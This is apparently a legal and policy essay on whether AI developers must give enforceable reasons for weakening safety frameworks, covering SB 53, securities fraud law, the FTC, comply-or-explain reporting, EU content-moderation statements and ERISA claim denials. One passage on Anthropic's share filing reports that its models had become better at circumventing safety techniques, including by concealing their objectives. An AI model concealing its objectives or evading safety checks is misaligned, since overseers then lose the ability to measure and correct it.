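Readers of the middle column can work out that the share of dangerous requests getting through on older accounts would rise from 0.5% to 2%. They also learn that competition was a reason and that some of the company's experts disagreed, but they can't copy the training method or the attack. By Anthropic's test, this version is not significantly redacted.

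A less honest company could publish only the sentence about improved training and mark everything else "withheld to protect trade secrets and public safety". A judge who read the memo privately would soon see that this label was false for the passages about the customers and the dissenting reviewers, but under SB 53 no judge would read the memo unless the Attorney General sued.

The company could conceal even more by writing a new, one-sentence justification instead of redacting the memo: "Improvements in our training methods have allowed us to simplify our filters." It would then have no redactions to describe, and SB 53's five-year retention rule, which covers only redacted information, would not stop it from deleting the memo. The Attorney General could argue that leaving out the rival made the sentence misleading, but would first need to know about the rival.

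## Securities and consumer-protection law as pressure to explain

A developer that publishes a misleading justification risks a penalty under SB 53. Investors who believed the justification can also sue for their losses, which can reach hundreds of millions of dollars, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against the developer if it deceived consumers. Frontier developers became more exposed to investor suits in November 2026, when Anthropic sold shares to the public.

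### Two ways for investors to sue

The main American rule against securities fraud is Rule 10b-5, which covers the shares of private companies as well as listed ones. An investor who sues under it must prove six things:

1. The company misstated a material fact, or left out a fact that made its statement misleading. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably think it significantly altered the "total mix" of information.
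2. The company knew that the statement was misleading, or was reckless about it.
3. The deception was connected with the purchase or sale of a security.
4. The investor relied on the statement. If the shares trade in an efficient market, courts presume this, because the price reflects public information.
5. The investor lost money.
6. The deception caused the loss.

The second element, intent to deceive, is often the hardest. The complaint must contain facts that make that intent at least as plausible as any innocent explanation. A 1995 law generally suspends discovery until the judge has ruled on the motion to dismiss, so investors usually have to find those facts without the company's emails.

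Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 is stricter but covers only registration statements, the documents that companies file before selling shares to the public. The company is liable even for an honest mistake, so buyers don't have to prove that it meant to deceive anyone, and they usually don't have to prove that they relied on the statement. The company can reduce the damages by showing that something else made the price fall. Buyers must also show that their shares were registered under that statement, as the U.S. Supreme Court confirmed in *Slack Technologies v. Pirani* (2023), which becomes difficult once insiders' shares start trading alongside the new ones.

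### Silence, half-truths and opinions

Neither law gives investors a right to an explanation. *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners* (2024) involved a company that owned terminals storing a heavy, high-sulphur fuel oil. The United Nations' shipping agency had adopted a limit on sulphur in ships' fuel, and investors alleged that the company never told them how much of its business depended on the oil. When the company announced in 2018 that customers were renting less storage, its shares fell by about 41%.

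The Supreme Court held unanimously that silence alone does not violate the part of Rule 10b-5 that covers misleading statements, though half-truths do. The Court compared silence to a child not telling his parents that he ate a whole cake, and a half-truth to his telling them only that he had dessert. A developer that drops a safety test and says nothing is merely silent, but if it announces that it has "updated" its tests without mentioning that it dropped one, that is closer to a half-truth.

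Section 11 imposes liability for omitting matters that a registration statement must cover, such as the main risks of the investment, but those matters don't include the reasons for changing a safety policy. Listed companies must promptly disclose amendments to the ethics code that covers their top executives, but they only have to describe the amendments, not justify them.

A company can also mislead investors with an opinion. Omnicare, which supplied medicines to nursing homes, wrote in a registration statement that it believed its contracts were legal. The government later accused it of taking kickbacks. In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion isn't false merely because it is wrong. It can still mislead if the company leaves out facts about how it formed the opinion and those facts conflict with what a reasonable investor would assume.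 The Court gave the example, among others, of a company that declares its conduct lawful without having consulted a lawyer. However, a company doesn't have to mention every junior employee who disagreed.

"We believe our safeguards remain adequate" is the same kind of statement. If the developer had never tested its safeguards, or its own testers had concluded that the safeguards failed, the statement could mislead investors even if the chief executive believed it.

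### Ethics codes, a coal mine and an oil rig

Courts usually reject claims based on general promises of good conduct. The health insurer in *Singh v. Cigna* (2019) had published a code of ethics that stressed integrity and had told investors that it had policies for complying with the law. Regulators then barred it from enrolling new Medicare patients for serious compliance failures. A federal appeals court in New York called the code "a textbook example of puffery", meaning statements too general for a reasonable investor to rely on.

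In *Retail Wholesale v. Hewlett-Packard* (2017), a chief executive had promoted his company's ethics code, then resigned after an investigation found that he had broken it. The appeals court for the western states held that such a code is "inherently aspirational", worrying that a contrary ruling could turn any misconduct at a company with a published code into securities fraud. The decision binds federal courts in California, where Anthropic and OpenAI have their headquarters.

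Lawsuits over specific statements about safety have been more successful. An explosion at a Massey Energy coal mine killed 29 miners in 2010. Massey had told investors that its injury rate was better than the industry average, and investors sued, alleging that the reported rate was false. A judge let the case proceed in 2012, and the company that had bought Massey settled it for $265 million.

Two weeks after the mine explosion, the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded and killed 11 workers. BP had been telling investors about its safety reforms since 15 people died at one of its refineries in 2005. Investors alleged that BP had exaggerated its progress and had not disclosed that its new safety system did not cover contractor-owned rigs such as Deepwater Horizon. The judge dismissed claims over many of BP's vaguer statements but allowed some claims over specific ones.

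The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) brought its own case against Boeing over the 737 MAX. After the first of two fatal crashes, Boeing said the plane was "as safe as any airplane that has ever flown the skies". An internal review had already found that the plane's flight-control software posed a safety issue, and Boeing was redesigning it. Boeing paid $200 million in 2022 without admitting the charges. The statement sounds like puffery on its own, but Boeing made it in response to a specific worry and knew of facts that undercut it.

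A statement's subject, ethics or safety, therefore mattered less than whether someone could check it against facts the company had at the time. Massey's injury rate was either right or wrong, while Hewlett-Packard's code set out how employees ought to behave.

For a frontier developer, "safety is at the core of our mission" is almost certainly puffery, while "we tested every model for bioweapons risk before release" is a factual claim that can be checked. A promise such as "we will pause if our safeguards fall behind" is harder to classify, because breaking a promise does not by itself make it fraudulent. An investor would have to show that the company never meant to keep it or had already decided to drop it.

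The wording of an announcement may create more legal risk than the change it announces. When Anthropic loosened its pause commitment in 2024, it wrote that it was "maintaining" the commitment. An investor could call that a half-truth. But Anthropic published the new policy at the same time, so it could answer that the loosened terms were part of the "total mix" of information available to investors. That defence works well against investors because the law expects them to read what is public, even though Zhu found that readers of developers' summaries would miss many of the changes.

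### What developers tell their investors

Anthropic filed its registration statement on 26 October 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). Its risk section ran to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's when that company went public, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). Anthropic warned that its models could develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes the consequences it described: "safety incidents, regulatory intervention, or reputational harm". All of these matter to shareholders, and such a list would include deaths only because of their effect on the business.

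Some of the warnings are more informative than anything in a typical changelog. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic told investors its models had become better at circumventing some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives. The company added that its ability to measure how well the models are aligned "may decline as a result", and that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

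Anthropic was also fairly plain about how far it would restrain itself. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026), who blogs as thezvi, concluded from the filing that the company would accept outside evaluators on its premises but would otherwise slow down only if the rest of the industry did too. He also thought the company was "downplaying" both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. Anthropic has always kept the right to revise its safety policy, so an investor who later complained about a weakened commitment would have to explain why they had expected it to last.

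Anthropic had a reason to stress the financial cost of its safety positions, since too much caution is also a risk for investors. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company warned these positions could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action".

Outside shareholders who want better explanations can sell their shares, complain or sue, but they cannot easily get them by voting. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a structure in which the Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses a majority of the directors and a company owned by the seven founders has 50.1% of the votes on most other matters.

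According to Ortutay, risk factors took up 38 of the more than 250 pages in a filing by SpaceX, which owns xAI, compared with 93 of 335 in Anthropic's. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) reported in September that OpenAI also had lawyers working on a listing. Google's parent company, Alphabet, has warned investors since 2019 that AI products can raise ethical and legal problems that damage its brands.

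A company can mislead investors by presenting a risk as hypothetical when it has already come true. In 2018 Google found that a bug in its social network, Google+, had exposed users' private data. Staff warned in an internal memo that disclosure would attract regulators. Alphabet then told investors twice that its risk factors had not materially changed. In 2021 an appeals court let a fraud claim against Alphabet proceed on that reasoning, and the company later agreed to pay $350 million. Similarly, an AI developer that warns its safeguards "may" fall behind could be liable if it knows that they already have.

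As of early December 2026, no shareholder appears to have sued a frontier developer over its safety framework. The most similar suits concern other uses of AI. Tesla shareholders, for example, accused the company and Elon Musk of exaggerating the safety of its driver-assistance software. A California judge dismissed their complaint in 2024, finding that some of the statements were puffery or predictions and that the shareholders had not shown others to be false.

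### The statement before Anthropic's share sale

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which accused the company of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public". Signatories included the Nobel-winning economist Oliver Hart, the law professors Lawrence Lessig and Laurence Tribe, and people who want AI built as fast as possible. The center's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) announced the statement as a challenge to the gap between the company's branding and its conduct.

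*'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the organisers accused Anthropic of dropping its unilateral commitments to pause, lobbying to weaken AI safety bills, and warning about self-improving AI while presenting it to investors as a core advantage. An Anthropic spokesperson, responding to safety critics in general, told Nolan (*Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, 2026) that the company wanted "a race to the top on safety" and remained true to its vision.

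The coalition also wrote that Anthropic had "quietly weakened its safety pledges". That is unfair as a description of the best-known change, which Anthropic announced at length, but it better fits the smaller changes Zhu found in the same revision, which Anthropic never mentioned.

The statement would be a weak basis for a securities claim. Anthropic had disclosed many of the dangers in its filing, and the critics publicised the dropped commitments before trading began, so a buyer would struggle to argue that either was hidden. Nolan reports that Anthropic's market value later fell from about $1.76 trillion at the end of the first day to closer to $1 trillion, but buyers who lost money would still have to identify a misleading statement.

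### A weaker promise and a higher share price

Suppose a developer has a billion shares worth $100 each. It has promised not to release any model with dangerous biological abilities until outside experts approve its safeguards. In March its executives decide to drop the promise, but they tell investors that outside review "remains in place". In April they disclose the decision. The company can now release models sooner, which investors expect to add $9 billion to its profits.

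The change also raises the chance of a disaster by one percentage point. A disaster would do $1 trillion of damage and wipe out the company, so shareholders face an expected loss of 1% of $100 billion, or $1 billion. Their net expected gain is $8 billion, and the share price rises to $108. The expected damage from the extra risk is $10 billion, most of which the company could not pay.

| Person | Effect of the change | Possible claim |
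|---|---|---|
| Bought shares in March and kept them | Gained $8 a share | None, without a loss |
| Sold shares in March after the false statement | Missed $8 a share | Rule 10b-5 |
| Owns no shares and could die in the disaster | Faces a higher risk | None under securities law |

The sellers could satisfy every element of Rule 10b-5. They would complain that the company had concealed good news for investors by not disclosing that it was about to drop a safeguard. If they sold 20 million shares, they could claim up to $160 million, 160 times SB 53's maximum penalty for one violation.

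The materiality standard does not adequately protect the public because it depends on what matters to a reasonable investor, who may care about a pandemic but invests for profit. Even a dangerous change might not count as material if it barely affected the share price. People who face the extra risk also have no financial loss to claim, and in *Blue Chip Stamps v. Manor Drug Stores* (1975) the Supreme Court limited private suits under Rule 10b-5 to buyers and sellers of the securities.

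Even a disaster would not necessarily give investors a successful claim. Those who bought after the April announcement knew that the company had dropped its promise, so they could not say it had deceived them about it. The honest announcement would end the company's exposure to claims from new investors without reducing the danger. In BP's case, the courts also refused to let investors who had bought before the explosion sue as a class over their losses from the disaster, partly because some of them might have bought the shares even had they known of the higher risk.

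The SEC doesn't have to prove that investors relied on a statement or lost money, so it could bring a case even if the price had risen. It would still have to show that the statement was material to investors.

The rise in the example is an assumption. Anthropic raised money at a valuation of $380 billion in February 2026, the month it dropped its pause commitment, and at $965 billion in May, according to techtrenches.dev's *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*. Its revenue was growing very fast at the time, so the figures don't show that investors rewarded the change, though they suggest that investors didn't punish it much.

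Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, argues that AI companies should have to publish a second prospectus on the risks to people other than investors. This requirement would address the mismatch in the example more directly than a larger penalty for misleading shareholders.

### The Federal Trade Commission

Consumer-protection law avoids some of these problems. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". Under the FTC's policy, a statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. The FTC doesn't have to prove the company intended to deceive or that anyone lost money, and it presumes that a company's express claims are material.

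The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has used its power over unfair and deceptive practices against companies that quietly changed their promises. Gateway Learning, which sold the *Hooked on Phonics* reading course, had promised not to rent out customers' personal information without their consent. It started renting the information out anyway, then rewrote its privacy policy to allow the practice. In 2004 the FTC charged that applying the new policy to information collected under the old one was unfair. The company had to get customers' consent before sharing that information and give up the $4,608 it had earned. In February 2024, FTC staff warned AI companies that quietly changing their terms of service to use customers' data could be unfair or deceptive.

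Safety frameworks fit this precedent only partly. Gateway's customers had handed over their information relying on a promise about it. A developer that raises the danger threshold for its next model has not obviously taken anything back from its existing customers. The FTC would have a better case if the developer kept advertising the old commitment after dropping it, or sold a business a year's subscription by promising safeguards that it removed in the second month.

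Only the FTC can enforce section 5, and its remedies are limited. After *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), it can no longer recover consumers' money through its main route to court. It can usually order a company to stop, then seek penalties if the company breaks the order. Such orders often last 20 years, so a first violation can lead to long supervision.

Under the Trump administration, the FTC has kept acting against specific false claims about AI products. In 2025 it finalised an order against Workado, which had advertised a detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate when testing found it was 53% accurate on general text. It also ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, to explain how they assess the effects of companion chatbots on children. But in its AI plan, the administration told the FTC to review earlier cases that might burden innovation, and in December 2025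 the FTC cancelled a 2024 order against Rytr, a writing tool that could produce fake customer reviews. With these priorities, the FTC seems more likely to pursue a developer for inventing a test result than for describing a weakened commitment as an "update".

### Fuller reasons or vaguer promises

These laws give a developer's lawyers an incentive to prefer vague promises. "We will not release a model that fails this test" can become evidence in court, while "we aim to release models responsibly" almost never can. A 1995 law also protects listed companies' predictions and plans if they come with meaningful warnings, though not those made in an initial share offering. A non-binding goal with a list of caveats gives a company close to ideal legal protection. Anthropic moved some of its plans into a roadmap of non-binding goals eight months before it filed to sell shares. It gave other reasons,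 and nobody has shown that securities law influenced the decision.

Liability can also make a company disclose more. Anthropic's lawyers had good reason to include the admission about models concealing their objectives, because under section 11 even an innocent omission could have cost the company money. The company described at length what might go wrong, but did not explain why it had changed any particular commitment. The threat of liability works best for getting companies to disclose facts. A developer can usually avoid liability for its reasons by keeping them general or giving none.

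Once a large developer publishes the justification that California's SB 53 requires, investors can challenge it as a half-truth. If a listed developer loosened a test to keep up with a rival but mentioned only better technology, it could face damages far above SB 53's penalty, but only if the omission mattered to investors and some of them had lost money.

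## Why explanations become boilerplate when nobody judges them

Investors can sue over a false explanation, but a true one can still be boilerplate, which is standard wording that satisfies a duty to explain without telling the reader anything about the particular decision. British listed companies and online platforms in the EU have written enough explanations for researchers to measure how common boilerplate is. The listed companies must explain departures from a governance code, and the platforms must tell users why they removed a post or suspended an account.

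### Comply or explain

In 1992 a committee under Sir Adrian Cadbury wrote Britain's first corporate governance code, after several large companies had failed unexpectedly. The committee doubted that one structure would suit every board, so it let listed companies depart from the code if they published their reasons. Other countries, including Germany and Austria, have adopted this arrangement, known as "comply or explain". *Thirty Years and Done* (Cheffins and Reddy, 2022) credits the original code with revolutionising British corporate governance but calls for abolishing its much longer successor.

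That successor, the UK Corporate Governance Code, covers matters such as the chair's independence and how long they may serve. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), a regulator of accounting and auditing, maintains the code. A company that doesn't follow a provision must say so and give its reasons, as HSF Kramer's *FRC report on improving comply or explain reporting* (2021) explains. The Listing Rules impose this duty, so a company that gives no reason breaks a binding rule.

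Shareholders judge whether a company's reason is any good. Under the 1998 version of the code, "it must be for shareholders and others to evaluate" the company's statement. The thinking was that shareholders bear the cost of bad governance, can vote directors out, and may know whether an unusual board suits a particular business. An official who ruled on each explanation might also turn a flexible code into a rigid one. The FRC reads a sample of annual reports each year and publishes general criticism, but it doesn't decide whether a particular company's reasons are good enough.

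Readers of these explanations can compare a company's conduct with a fixed list of provisions, because somebody other than the company wrote the code. An AI developer writes its own safety framework, so readers of its justification may not notice that the developer has dropped a commitment.

### Telling a reason from boilerplate

In 2014 the European Commission adopted a non-binding recommendation on the quality of these explanations. For each departure, a company should:

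1. explain how it has departed from the provision;
2. describe its reasons;
3. describe how it made the decision internally;
4. give a date by which it expects to comply, if the departure is temporary;
5. describe what it does instead, if anything, and how that serves the provision's purpose.

In *Corporate Governance in the UK* (2005), Arcot, Bruno and Faure-Grimaud used a simpler test. They called an explanation specific if it contained facts about the company's own circumstances that a reader could check, and general otherwise. They did not ask whether the reason made business sense.

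Two of their examples concern a provision that asked boards to name a senior independent director to whom people could take concerns. Reuters had not named one in 1999 because its board considered the appointment "to be unnecessary at present", which only restates the decision. The engineering group BBA had not named one in 1998 either, but explained that three non-executive directors had joined within the past year and that the board needed time to settle. A shareholder could check when the directors had joined and ask again a year later. BBA's explanation would still fall short of the Commission's list because it gave no date for a decision.

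GlaxoSmithKline's explanation in 2002 shows that a reason can be specific without being convincing. The drug company gave its executives two-year notice periods, although the code recommended one year or less, and cited "the need to protect GlaxoSmithKline's intellectual property rights". Its contracts barred executives from competing with it after they left, and it argued that the longer notice was fair compensation for such restrictions. A sceptical shareholder could reply that executives benefit from long notice periods and that the company could have paid for the restrictions more cheaply, whereas Reuters's explanation was not specific enough to dispute in this way.

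In June 2026, Anthropic said it revised a weapons threshold "to better track the threat model of concern". That reason is boilerplate by either test, because it doesn't identify any fault in the old threshold.

### How many explanations were specific

Arcot and colleagues read the annual reports of 245 large non-financial British companies from the end of 1998 to mid-2004. They checked each report for compliance with eight provisions, which produced 10,288 cases. Companies complied in 8,712 of them (84.7%). In the rest, companies gave no explanation about 20% of the time, a general one about 60% of the time and a specific one about 20% of the time.

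The share of specific explanations rose after 2001, but mostly because companies with poor explanations began to comply sooner than the others. Companies tended to repeat the same explanation each year until they complied. Arcot and colleagues found only one company in the sample that stopped following a provision and gave a specific, checkable reason that wasn't temporary. That is a discouraging precedent for framework changes, because a developer that weakens a safeguard is also abandoning something it used to do.

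A 2009 study by the consultancy RiskMetrics for the European Commission found a similar pattern among 270 listed companies in 18 EU countries. It distinguished specific or temporary explanations from those that were missing, general or limited to describing what the company did instead. In more than 60% of departures, the company had not explained itself adequately.

Both studies may judge one kind of argument slightly too harshly. Seidl, Sanderson and Roberts (2013) examined 257 listed companies in Britain and Germany and sorted their explanations into three kinds. Some were deficient because they gave no real reason. Others relied on the company's circumstances, such as its size. In the third kind, which they called principled, the company argued that the provision itself was ineffective or harmful. Such an argument might contain no facts about the company and still be a serious reason.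 Anthropic's argument against pausing unilaterally is of this kind. Readers who dispute it need evidence about the rule and its effects as well as about the company.

### Shareholders who don't read

Comply or explain depends on shareholders rejecting bad explanations, and there is little sign that they did. Arcot and colleagues compared two imaginary share portfolios, one of companies that complied fully with the code or gave specific explanations, and one of companies that departed from it with a general explanation or none. The first returned about 5% more a year, and over 12% more after adjusting for company size and the ratio of book value to market value.

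The explanations contained useful information, and investors who had been reading them closely would have bid up the better companies' shares until most of the gap disappeared. The gap doesn't prove that a better explanation raises the share price, because well-run companies may explain themselves better, and the calculation did not control for the tendency of rising shares to keep rising.

MacNeil and Li (2006) suggested that this indifference arose because investors used returns as a substitute for judging the reasons. They studied a small group of Britain's largest companies that repeatedly departed from the code, and found that investors seemed to tolerate the departures while the shares performed well.

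The supermarket chain Morrisons fits that account. According to Arcot and colleagues, it had long departed from six of the eight provisions with poor explanations or none, and its board had no non-executive directors. Shareholders did not appear to object while profits were good. In July 2004, soon after buying a rival, Morrisons issued the first profit warning in its 106-year history, and three more followed. Shareholders then pressed for a different board rather than a better explanation of the old one, and Morrisons appointed its first non-executive director in March 2005 and four more by September.

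Investors in an AI developer who judged it by returns in the same way might not question a weakened safeguard until something went wrong.

### Years of guidance

The FRC has tried to improve explanations by asking for better ones. *More scrutiny on the way for 'comply or explain'* (Hinks, 2015) reports that its chairman promised in 2015 to scrutinise them. In 2021 the FRC published detailed advice after finding that unexpectedly many companies claimed full compliance but could not demonstrate it. FM magazine's *UK FRC* reports that a later review still found unexplained departures and "instances of boilerplate reporting". The FRC (2024) thought that the quality of explanations could still be improved.

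The 2025 review was more positive, calling companies' explanations "clear, meaningful and context-specific", as quoted in ICAEW's *Governance reporting* (2025). A year later, 39 of the 100 companies in the sample had departed from at least one provision, up from 25, according to the FRC's *Value of UK Corporate Governance Code flexibility highlighted in latest reporting review* (2026). Some explained the risks of their approach, how they were addressing them and whether the arrangement was temporary. But the FRC again found the quality of explanations "inconsistent" and in need of improvement.

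The code is meant to be flexible, so the rise in departures is not necessarily a bad sign. The 2026 review was also the first to assess companies against a new version of the code, and the first to look separately at smaller companies, which departed slightly more often. Guidance may well have helped some companies that wanted to explain themselves properly, but more than a decade of reminders has not made good explanations routine.

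### Billions of reasons

Online platforms write explanations on a different scale. Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires a platform that removes or hides a post, or suspends an account, to send the affected user a "statement of reasons". The statement must give the facts behind the decision, identify the law or platform rule the user broke, explain why the content broke it, and tell the user how to appeal. It must be as precise and specific as reasonably possible.

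Platforms must also send a copy of each statement, without personal data, to a public database that the European Commission opened in September 2023. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) reports that the database listed more than 4.7 billion statements on 16 November 2026.

Researchers soon found that many of the statements were nearly identical. In *Automated Transparency*, Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues (2024) analysed 131 million statements that large platforms submitted over ten days in November 2023. One field requires the platform to describe the facts it relied on, in up to 5,000 characters. Google Shopping, which filed more than half of the statements, entered the same paragraph in 99.5% of them, listing the kinds of information Google considers in general, such as "product data, website quality, merchant information". In 98.5% of its statements, TikTok wrote only that it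 had made the decision after an investigation on its own initiative. Facebook and Instagram used two sentences between them, one for content and one for accounts.

A later audit, *When Transparency Falls Short* (Tessa, Shahi and colleagues, 2026), found little progress. It examined 1.58 billion statements from the eight largest social media platforms in Europe, covering March to October 2024. Platforms must choose a category for each decision, and one option is a vague catch-all for anything outside the scope of the service. The catch-all's average share fell only from 42.68% in the database's early months to 41.04%. YouTube and Snapchat used it much less than before, but Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn and X used it more. Four of the eight platforms never filled in any of the optional fields for further detail.

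Brandes read a much smaller sample closely, taking one statement from each of 25 platforms. In 18 of them, no free-text field explained why the item broke the rule. On a stricter reading, the number was 24. One platform had filled the compulsory field for facts with "VIDE", French for "empty", which an automatic check for blank fields would accept. Brandes concluded that requiring a field ensures that platforms enter something, but not that they answer the question.

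These findings have limits. Brandes had a language model code his sample and then checked it himself, and nearly all the statements came from a single day. The audits covered the database, not the messages users received, which may have been more detailed. But the database is what the public and researchers can use to check the platforms, and the reasons are mostly missing from it.

### Why companies write boilerplate

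Cost is a poor explanation for boilerplate from British companies, which have only a few departures to explain each year and employ lawyers to write their annual reports. It is a more obvious explanation for the platforms, which were filing more than 12 million statements a day in the sample that Kaushal and colleagues studied. But even platforms can give specific reasons cheaply, because a template with a space for the actual fault costs little more than one without. AliExpress, a Chinese marketplace that automated most of its decisions, told sellers that they had selected the wrong brand name for a product, or that a product looked too much like another company's logo.

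The Commission's form may also contribute to the boilerplate. Ranucci, Leijten and Graus point out in *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (2026) that the form's catch-all category overlaps with the specific ones, since both cover matters such as age restrictions. Any breach of a specific rule is also a breach of the platform's terms, so a platform can truthfully choose the vague label.

Fear of liability is a plausible cause of boilerplate, but it is harder to show. A specific reason gives a critic or a court something to disprove, and Ranucci and colleagues suggest that a platform worried about enforcement may be safer choosing the broad category. They also had a language model sort the rules of 31 online services into the Commission's categories, and it chose a catch-all category more often than any other. A model can't be sued, so this result is evidence against the liability explanation,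 but it is weak evidence because the model often disagreed with the human who checked it. Liability probably matters more to AI developers, who can face securities suits over specific statements about safety, than to a company explaining why it has no senior independent director.

Reader indifference is a good explanation for British boilerplate, given how investors behaved, but it doesn't explain the boilerplate that online platforms write for their users, who care a great deal. Users filed 165 million internal appeals in two years and won about 30% of them, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission reported on implementation of user speech rights* (2026). In Germany, people who complained to the national regulator in 2025 objected mainly to inadequate reasons for account suspensions and to opaque removals, according to heise online's *DSA Report*.

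So interested readers are not enough if they can't reject an explanation, and the power to vote out directors achieved little when shareholders weren't interested. A user who appeals successfully gets the post back, but the platform can use the same template the next day. Neither system has anyone who regularly reads individual explanations and sends back the bad ones. By contrast, borrowers and regulators can enforce the American law on the notices lenders send to borrowers they refuse.

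The lack of a judge can't fully explain the boilerplate either. About a fifth of the British departures came with specific reasons even though no official was checking, and AliExpress was under the same law as Google Shopping. No one has run an experiment in which a reviewer checks only some companies' explanations.

The Digital Services Act also shows that the power to review explanations has little effect if it isn't used. National regulators can fine platforms that break Article 17, and the Commission can fine the largest ones, but the article sets no benchmark for how specific a reason must be. Courts can still apply it to a single user's case. In July 2024 an Amsterdam court held that X had broken Article 17 by failing to explain properly why it had restricted the visibility of a Dutch user, Danny Mekić. Regulators can't examine billions of statements this way. California's Attorney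 General enforces an equally vague duty to justify framework changes, but would have only a handful of justifications to read each year.

### Agencies write boilerplate too

A reader of the *Federal Register*, where U.S. agencies publish their rules, could object that agencies still write boilerplate even though courts review their explanations. In 2011 the Department of Labor decided that car dealerships could owe overtime pay to service advisors, the employees who sell repairs to customers. It had accepted the opposite view since 1978, and dealers had set wages accordingly. To explain the change, the department said little more than that it believed its new interpretation was reasonable.

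In *Encino Motorcars v. Navarro* (2016), the U.S. Supreme Court observed that the department had "said almost nothing" about why it had changed its mind, and held that courts should therefore give the new rule no deference. But a British company that writes the same sentence in its annual report loses nothing unless its shareholders object.

Agencies also seem to take more care when someone can challenge them. Under the Regulatory Flexibility Act of 1980, an agency must analyse how a rule would affect small businesses, unless it certifies that the effect will not be significant and explains why. Courts at first had almost no power to review these certifications, and small businesses complained that agencies treated them as a formality. In 1996 Congress let small businesses sue and required agencies to state a factual basis for each certification. Government auditors continued to find uneven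 compliance, partly because the law still did not define a "significant" effect.

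## Private companies that already owe enforceable reasons

An American insurer that refuses a worker's disability claim must give specific reasons, hand over its file and defend the refusal in court. Lenders must give reasons to applicants they turn down, and operators of nuclear and chemical plants must write down why a change is safe enough before they make it. These duties are decades older than the AI laws, so there is evidence of how private companies behave under them.

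### What an insurer must tell a refused claimant

The Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA) governs most benefits that private American employers provide, including health cover and disability insurance. Under section 503, as the Department of Labor quotes it, a plan that refuses a claim must set out "the specific reasons for such denial" and allow a "full and fair review". The department's rules, in eCFR's *Claims procedure*, add detail. A letter refusing disability benefits must include:

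- the specific reasons, and the plan terms on which they rest;
- why the plan disagreed with the claimant's doctors, with any expert it consulted, and with a Social Security finding that the claimant is disabled;
- the internal rules it relied on, or a statement that it has none;
- any further information the claimant needs to supply, and why;
- how to appeal, and the right to sue.

A plan must explain why it disagreed with an expert it hired, even if it ignored the advice. Under a similar rule, a developer that overruled its own safety staff would have to say why.

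The claimant can also get free copies of the claim file without suing. The file includes everything submitted, considered or generated in making the decision, whether or not the plan relied on it, so it is close to an agency's whole record.

A claimant has 180 days to appeal within the plan. The person who decides the appeal cannot be the person who refused the claim or that person's subordinate, and must not defer to the first decision. Before refusing a disability claim on a new ground, the plan must show the claimant the new reasoning in time for a reply. It may not hire, pay or promote its disability staff according to how likely they are to support refusals. If a plan breaks these rules in more than a trivial way, it can no longer require the claimant to finish the internal appeal. The rules then treat the claim as refused "without the exercise of discretion", which generally means that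 a judge owes the refusal no deference.

### Wanda Glenn's claim

Wanda Glenn worked for the department store chain Sears. MetLife both ran and insured Sears's disability plan, so it paid for every claim it accepted. Glenn applied in 2000 because of a heart condition that left her tired and short of breath. MetLife paid her for the first 24 months, when the plan required only that she be unable to do her own job. It also sent her to lawyers who helped her apply for Social Security, and in April 2002 a Social Security judge found that she could not do any job she might qualify for. MetLife received three-quarters of her backdated Social Security benefits to offset what it had paid her.

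After 24 months, the plan's test for disability became much like Social Security's. MetLife decided that Glenn could work full time at a desk and stopped paying her benefits. She appealed within the plan, lost and sued. The file, but not the reason MetLife had given her, showed that it had stressed one medical report that favoured refusal, played down others that did not, and failed to give its own experts all the evidence.

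The trial judge ruled for MetLife, but an appeals court set the refusal aside, and the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the appeals court's ruling in *Metropolitan Life Insurance Co. v. Glenn* (2008). Glenn won even though the courts reviewed MetLife's decision under a deferential standard.

The courts deferred because of *Firestone Tire & Rubber Co. v. Bruch* (1989). Firestone had sold its plastics division and refused severance pay to workers who kept their jobs under the new owner. The Supreme Court held that judges should decide such claims afresh, unless the plan gives its administrator discretion to interpret its terms or decide who qualifies. Employers and insurers soon wrote that discretion into their plans. A witness later complained to the Senate Finance Committee that courts had to defer as long as "certain language is written into the insurance policy". A benefit plan can therefore get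 deference through its own wording, without needing the expertise or grant of authority from Congress that earns deference for an agency.

In *Glenn*, the Supreme Court held that a company has a conflict of interest if it both decides claims and pays them. Judges still defer to the company's decision, but they must weigh the conflict along with everything else. The conflict counts for more if the company has a history of biased decisions, and for less if it separates its claims staff from its finance staff or penalises wrong decisions whichever side they favour. MetLife's conflict seemed more serious because the company had profited from Social Security's finding that Glenn could not work, then profited again by deciding that she could.

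Chief Justice Roberts agreed with the result but thought a conflict should matter only if evidence showed that it had affected the decision. His test is more predictable, but claimants would have to prove a motive that the company has an incentive to keep out of the file. The majority's approach would suit developers better, because a developer could earn some trust by separating the people who judge its thresholds from those responsible for sales.

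### Reasons first given in court

Several appeals courts apply something like the *Chenery* rule to benefit plans. In *Harlick v. Blue Shield of California* (2012), a woman with severe anorexia had spent months in a residential clinic. Blue Shield refused to pay, saying her plan did not cover residential care. In court it also argued that the treatment had not been medically necessary. The appeals court for the western states refused to consider that argument because Blue Shield had not raised it when denying the claim. The court held that the company had to pay.

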